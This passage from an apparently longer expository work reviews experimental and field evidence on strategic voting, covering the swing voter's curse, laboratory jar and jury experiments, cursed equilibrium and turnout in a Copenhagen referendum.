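All these procedures require voters to know a good deal about one another. In the example with forecasts, suppose that supporters of the restriction are 26% of the electorate and opponents 24%, but contingent voters still believe the figures are 20% and 30%. When the risk is low, the favourable share is 56% instead of 50%. That is above every contingent voter's forecast, so a needless restriction passes. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that without common knowledge of how many voters are of each type, no procedure, including theirs, can both make honesty stable against manipulation by groups and reliably give the majority what it wants. A poll that mixes partisans' answers with everyone else's is open to the same error.

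The dividing line in the redesigned procedure must be similarly precise. Few people could say what P(l|L) / [P(l|L) + P(h|H)] is, so Deng and colleagues propose deriving it from easier questions. Voters estimate how many others saw l and how likely L is, then answer both questions again as if they had seen the opposite signal. A Hill resident with an even prior would put the share at 42% and the probability at 67% if she saw l, and at 35% and 40% if she saw h. Dividing the difference between the shares by the difference between the probabilities gives D = 0.25, from which the dividing line can be calculated. But with a majority of 85%, the median line has to fall between 36.25% and 42.5% to withstand any strategy Lake might use. If Hill's residents overestimate both shares by five points, the line moves to 44%, and Lake can win.

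The results could also be hard to defend in public. In the week of alarming case counts, the forecast procedure could reject the restriction even though 60% of voters said that their evidence had made them more inclined towards it, because voters had expected more than 60% to say so. Han doubts that people would trust such an elaborate mechanism, and prefers a poll partly because elections already have polls. But ordinary opinion polls ask people how they intend to vote, which reveals less than their evidence would. In the same week, contingent voters who regard the two mistakes as equally bad would all tell a pollster that they favour the status quo, whichever signal they saw.

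Finally, pooling evidence helps only if people have separate evidence. Suppose the risk is low, but a false report that everyone has read raises the share who see h from 60% to 80%. About 81 of the 101 voters will then report h in the poll. Anyone who treats these answers as independent signals will be more than 99.9% sure that the risk is high.

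## Whether people vote as these arguments say

The arguments so far assume that voters can work out how to vote, or at least act as if they had. Economists have tested this mostly in laboratories, where the experimenter controls what each voter knows. Uninformed subjects often abstain or vote to offset partisans' votes, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But most subjects fail to find the right vote when doing so requires reasoning about hypothetical cases.

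### Abstaining and cancelling partisans

Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey ran the first laboratory test of the swing voter's curse, in groups of seven voters who shared a goal. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), they conclude that participants voted as if they knew about the curse, though participants did not fully allow for it. They repeated the test with groups up to three times as large in *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections* (2007).

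In the larger version, 80 New York University students voted in groups of 17 or 21 on whether a hidden jar was red or yellow. Each had a one-in-four chance of drawing a coloured ball, which revealed the answer, and otherwise learned nothing. They could vote for either colour or abstain, at no cost, and all wanted the majority to name the right jar. Computers added 0, 6 or 12 votes, always for red. In half the sessions the two jars were equally likely, and in the other half the red jar had a probability of 5/9.

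The sessions with unequal odds are the better test, because an uninformed voter who simply backed the likelier jar would vote red every time. Uninformed voters in those sessions chose as follows, with the equilibrium predictions in brackets:

| Computer votes for red | Voted red | Voted yellow | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 88% (100%) |
| 6 | 11% (0%) | 35% (32%) | 54% (68%) |
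| 12 | 18% (0%) | 62% (69%) | 21% (31%) |

Most of them abstained when there were no partisans, and most voted for the less likely jar when there were twelve. They also changed their behaviour as soon as the number of computer votes changed.

The groups' decisions were less impressive. *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey 2008) gives the corrected figures in a note. When the jar was red, every group was right. When it was yellow, groups were right 97% of the time with no computer votes, 89% with six and 53% with twelve, where the theory predicts 98%.

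The bottom row of the table explains the last figure. When the jar is yellow and the computer casts twelve votes for red, about five people in a group of 21 know the answer and vote yellow. The other sixteen or so cast about 9.8 votes for yellow and 2.8 for red. Yellow therefore gets 15.0 votes on average and red gets 14.8, so the result is close to a coin toss. If the uninformed had followed the equilibrium plan, yellow would have led by about four votes. Most people's votes were consistent with the theory, but the minority who voted red were enough to cancel the informed voters' influence.

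The abstentions alone would be weak evidence of strategic voting, since someone who feels she knows nothing may prefer to leave the choice to others regardless of what a tie would imply. The yellow votes are stronger evidence, because neither indifference nor lack of confidence would lead people to vote for the less likely jar, and to do so more often as more computers voted red. But they could still have been following a rule of thumb, such as cancelling any votes that ignore the facts and leaving the decision to informed voters.

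### When poorly informed voters know something

Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray (2019), in *Information Aggregation and Turnout in Proportional Representation*, tested both the swing voter's curse and the marginal voter's curse. In Valencia, 360 students voted in groups of six on the colour of a triangle. In each of 40 rounds, each student had a 40% chance of getting a signal that was right 95% of the time, and otherwise got one that was right 65% of the time. Under majority rule, everyone earned 100 points if the right colour won. Under the proportional rule, they earned a point for each percentage point of the vote that went to the right colour. A computer replaced some ballots with random partisan votes.

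The well-informed almost never abstained (2%), while the poorly informed did so 34% of the time. In theory, the poorly informed should either all abstain or all vote, depending on the rule and the share of partisans:

| Partisans | Majority rule, predicted | Majority rule, observed | Proportional rule, predicted | Proportional rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 43% | 100% | 37% |
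| 25% | 0% | 30% | 100% | 36% |
| 50% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 27% |

Herrera and colleagues conclude that people abstain more under the proportional rule, as the marginal voter's curse implies. That conclusion rests on the middle row, where the difference is six points. This difference is highly significant in their regression but not in a simpler test that compares group averages. In the top row, where the theory predicts no difference, abstention was slightly lower under the proportional rule.

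The large gap in turnout between well-informed and poorly informed voters is therefore well supported, but it could come from either strategic abstention or a habit of abstaining when unsure. Voters' response to partisans and voting rules could distinguish the two, but that response was weak here. Herrera and colleagues also report an earlier experiment by Morton and Tyran, in which poorly informed people tended to vote less than well-informed ones even when this made the group worse off. A norm of leaving decisions to experts would explain that result better than a calculation about whether one's vote will make or break a tie.

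In Valencia, 12% of those who voted went against their own signals, which doesn't happen in any equilibrium of this experiment. Poorly informed voters did this more often (16%) than well-informed ones (5%). Herrera and colleagues explain these votes as mistakes that people make more often when a mistake costs less. The loss to the group was modest, with average earnings about 8% below what equilibrium play would have produced.

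### Imagined ties and visible votes

Experiments modeled on juries can test the swing-voter argument's stranger prediction, that people will vote against useful evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six decide a question like a verdict, by majority or unanimous vote, with or without discussion first. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own evidence pointed to innocence. Under majority rule, where the standard theory gives voters no reason to do this, subjects followed their evidence.

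Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, doubt that this proves pivotal reasoning. A juror's best vote depends on how she thinks the others are voting, and the experimenters did not know what she thought. She may also have voted to convict simply because she disliked having the final say, since one vote to acquit settles the case under unanimity.

Their own experiment removes both problems by replacing the other voters with two computers whose rules the subject knows. One ball is drawn at random from a jar of ten, say seven red and three blue. The subject isn't told its colour, but the computers' votes depend on it. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and otherwise red. The subject also votes, and earns $2 if the majority votes for the ball's colour.

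She should always vote blue, however many balls are red. If the ball is red, the computers' votes have already decided the result for red, so her ballot changes nothing. If it is blue, her vote may make the right answer win. With seven red balls and computers that detect blue half the time, her vote is decisive in 15% of rounds, so voting red costs her 30 cents on average. That is a far stronger incentive than any voter has in a national election.

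Even so, after 45 rounds, 79% of subjects who got no feedback and 50% of those who saw the full result of every round had not found the right strategy. Most of these subjects voted either for the more common colour in the jar or for the colour the computers were more likely to choose.

Esponda and Vespa found that hints made little difference. They asked subjects whether their vote could change the majority's colour if the ball was red. Of the 76 who had not yet found the strategy, 62 answered correctly that it could not, but only five of the 76 began voting correctly afterwards. A full written explanation worked better, raising the share who voted correctly from 28% to 57% among subjects who got no feedback. In the round that exactly matched the explanation, 75% of all subjects voted correctly, but many voted incorrectly again when the two colours were swapped.

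The next experiment differed only in that new subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own. If one computer votes red and the other blue, the ball must be blue, and now only 22% failed to see this. Esponda and Vespa then asked the successful subjects to advise someone who would have to vote without seeing the computers' votes. Of these subjects, 79% gave the wrong advice, so most people who could draw the inference from a split vote they saw did not think of it when they had to imagine the split.

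This result casts doubt on a confident reading of the earlier experiments. One explanation is that people use rules of thumb, which work well in some settings and badly in others. With the red and yellow jars, cancelling biased votes and leaving the rest to experts was nearly the right plan. With the two computers, subjects could not abstain, and voting as the experts probably would meant choosing red when the right answer was blue. The experiments by Battaglini and colleagues therefore support the theory's description of how people vote in that setting, but don't show that people decide in the way the theory assumes.

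### Cursed equilibrium

The main rival account is cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin (2005) defined for auctions, trade and voting in *Cursed Equilibrium*. It assumes that each player correctly predicts how often others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A cursed bidder in the oil auction knows how often her rivals bid low, but does not fully see that low bids mean low estimates.

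A single number, χ, measures the mistake, from 0 for none to 1 for complete neglect. In a vote between two alternatives, a little algebra turns the definition into a simple rule. When a voter asks how likely high risk is given that her vote is pivotal, her answer is

χ × (her belief from her own evidence) + (1 − χ) × (the correct belief given a pivotal vote).

At χ = 0 she votes as the swing-voter argument recommends, and at χ = 1 she votes sincerely. In between, even an overwhelmingly informative tie moves her belief only part of the way. For example, in a large electorate with the 0.9 and 0.4 signals, an even prior and everyone else following their signals, a voter who sees h would put the probability that the risk is high at 69% on her own evidence. A tie makes it almost certain that the risk is low. Her cursed belief that the risk is high is therefore about 0.69χ, so she follows her signal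 if χ is above roughly 0.72.

If all voters are this cursed, voting according to their own signals is an equilibrium, and with these signals the correct option still almost always wins. The mistake does more harm in the week of alarming case counts, when sincere voters all back the status quo.

In the sessions where the red jar had a probability of 5/9, suppose that six or twelve computers vote red and the other uninformed voters abstain. A tie is then possible only if the jar is yellow, so a cursed voter puts the chance of red at χ × 5/9 and votes red only if χ exceeds 0.9. The many people who voted yellow cannot have been that cursed. The jury results also rule out complete neglect as a general account, since fully cursed jurors would never vote against their own evidence. But Esponda and Vespa note that Eyster and Rabin used partial neglect to explain the errors in the jury experiment.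 Eyster and Rabin also find that some degree of cursedness fits a broad range of experimental data better than none.

A single value of χ fits the two-computer experiment less well. A subject's vote there is pivotal only if the ball is blue, so a cursed subject votes red only if χ times the share of red balls exceeds one half. This requires a χ above 0.56 with nine red balls and above 0.83 with six. People who always voted for the more common colour were therefore close to fully cursed, while those who always voted blue were at most moderately cursed. Some people voted red even when most of the balls were blue, because the computers were likely to vote red, and no value of χ fits their behaviour.

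Esponda and Vespa's third experiment is a bigger problem. Subjects earned $2 if at least one of the three votes matched the colour of the ball. The other two votes came from computers, whose rules did not depend on that colour but guaranteed at least one red vote, so voting blue was certain to win the $2. Cursed equilibrium predicts no mistakes here, because the computers' votes carry no information about the ball, yet 65% of subjects failed to find the right strategy. Subjects seem to have had trouble thinking through unseen cases rather than judging what other people know.

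Cohen and Li (2022, revised 2025) alter cursed equilibrium so that players neglect information from hypothetical events but learn from events they observe. Their model fits the contrast between imagined and visible votes, but not the third experiment. Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, find a similar difficulty well beyond voting. People choose differently in auctions and other classic problems when the problem is presented in a way that focuses them on the cases where their choice matters, and this difference accounts for a large part of their usual mistakes.

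A poll before the vote lets people reason from a published total instead of an imagined tie, and these findings show that they handle that kind of evidence better. Voters would still have to interpret the total, which is harder than reading two computers' votes.

### Turnout in Copenhagen and ballots left partly blank

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually cannot control what voters know. People who know more about politics are more likely to vote and leave fewer blanks on their ballots, but they also tend to be older, better educated and more interested in politics.

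Lassen (2005) avoided part of this problem by studying a Copenhagen referendum on decentralising the city's government. Residents of four of the fifteen districts had received much more information about the choice than other residents, and they were more likely to vote. Because how much information people received depended on where they lived, not on whether they had looked for it, the comparison is good evidence that information raises turnout. It is less able to separate the effect of information from that of interest, since learning about a proposal can make people care about it. Herrera and colleagues cite two later studies, Banerjee and colleagues (2011) and Hogh and Larsen (2016), that also find a causal effect.

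None of this shows that the uninformed stayed at home for strategic reasons. As Battaglini and colleagues point out, the economist John Matsusaka offered a simpler explanation, that people get satisfaction from voting for the side they think is right. On that account, a person who learns more becomes surer of her choice and so gets more satisfaction from voting, regardless of what other people know.

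To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to change what other voters know. If people abstain to defer, informing four districts should lower turnout in the other eleven, whose residents now have better-informed people to defer to. If Matsusaka is right, turnout there should not change. Comparing turnout in the four districts with turnout in the eleven cannot settle this, because a fall in the eleven would widen the gap just as a larger rise in the four would. Lassen thought field data were too limited to test the finer points of pivotal voting.

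One advantage of blank ballots as evidence is that the voter has already made the trip to the polls. The Illinois voters who skipped the constitutional amendment are one example. Herrera and colleagues give another from Peru's 2011 national elections, where 12% of voters cast no valid vote for president, 23% cast none for Congress and 39% cast none for the Andean Parliament, a regional assembly. They also cite Wattenberg, McAllister and Salvanto (2000), who found that lack of political knowledge was the most important factor in partly completed ballots.

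The swing-voter argument predicts this pattern if people know least about the Andean Parliament, but we would also expect it if they care least about that parliament. Voting is compulsory in Peru, so some of these people would probably not have come by choice, and invalid votes include protests and errors as well as blanks. Both assemblies were elected by proportional representation, so if the blanks were strategic, the marginal voter's curse explains them better than the fear of breaking a tie.

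### No direct test of organised blocs

Experiments have not tested whether an organised minority can overturn an informed majority under uncertainty. In the experiments with partisans, computers cast the partisan votes, so nobody on that side could choose a plan. The human subjects all wanted the same result, as did the people who held discussions in the jury experiment. The thresholds in the earlier sections, such as the bloc of 30% that a majority of 60% can tolerate, therefore remain theoretical. The simulations with language models do not test them either, because the agents were not people and did not have opposed preferences.

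An experimenter could test part of the theory quite easily by assigning 15 people to Hill and 10 to Lake, giving everyone signals that are right 80% of the time, and letting Lake's residents talk before they receive theirs. When the school is going to Hill, the tax passes about 78% of the time if everyone follows their own signal, but only about 40% of the time if all of Lake votes against it. That difference is large enough to detect, and the experiment would also show whether Lake's residents discover this strategy without help.

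The exact thresholds would be much harder to test, because in small groups the tax's chance of passing falls steadily as the bloc grows. With 25 voters, a bloc of five lowers that chance to about 62%, even though five voters are only 20% of the electorate, well below the theoretical limit.

Existing experiments offer some insight into the majority's task, which is harder than the bloc's because the majority's safest plan often requires the right proportion of its members to vote against their evidence. In experiments by Battaglini and colleagues, uninformed voters came fairly close to the right proportion, but only after repeated elections in which they knew exactly how many partisans they faced.

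Ordinary mistakes would help the bloc too. Suppose everybody in the 60–40 electorate tries to follow her signal but, as in Valencia, 12% of votes go the wrong way. This has the same effect as lowering the signals' accuracy from 80% to about 73%. When the school is going to Hill, support for the tax falls from 56% to about 54.6%, and the bloc needed to defeat the tax shrinks from 30% of the electorate to about 17%.
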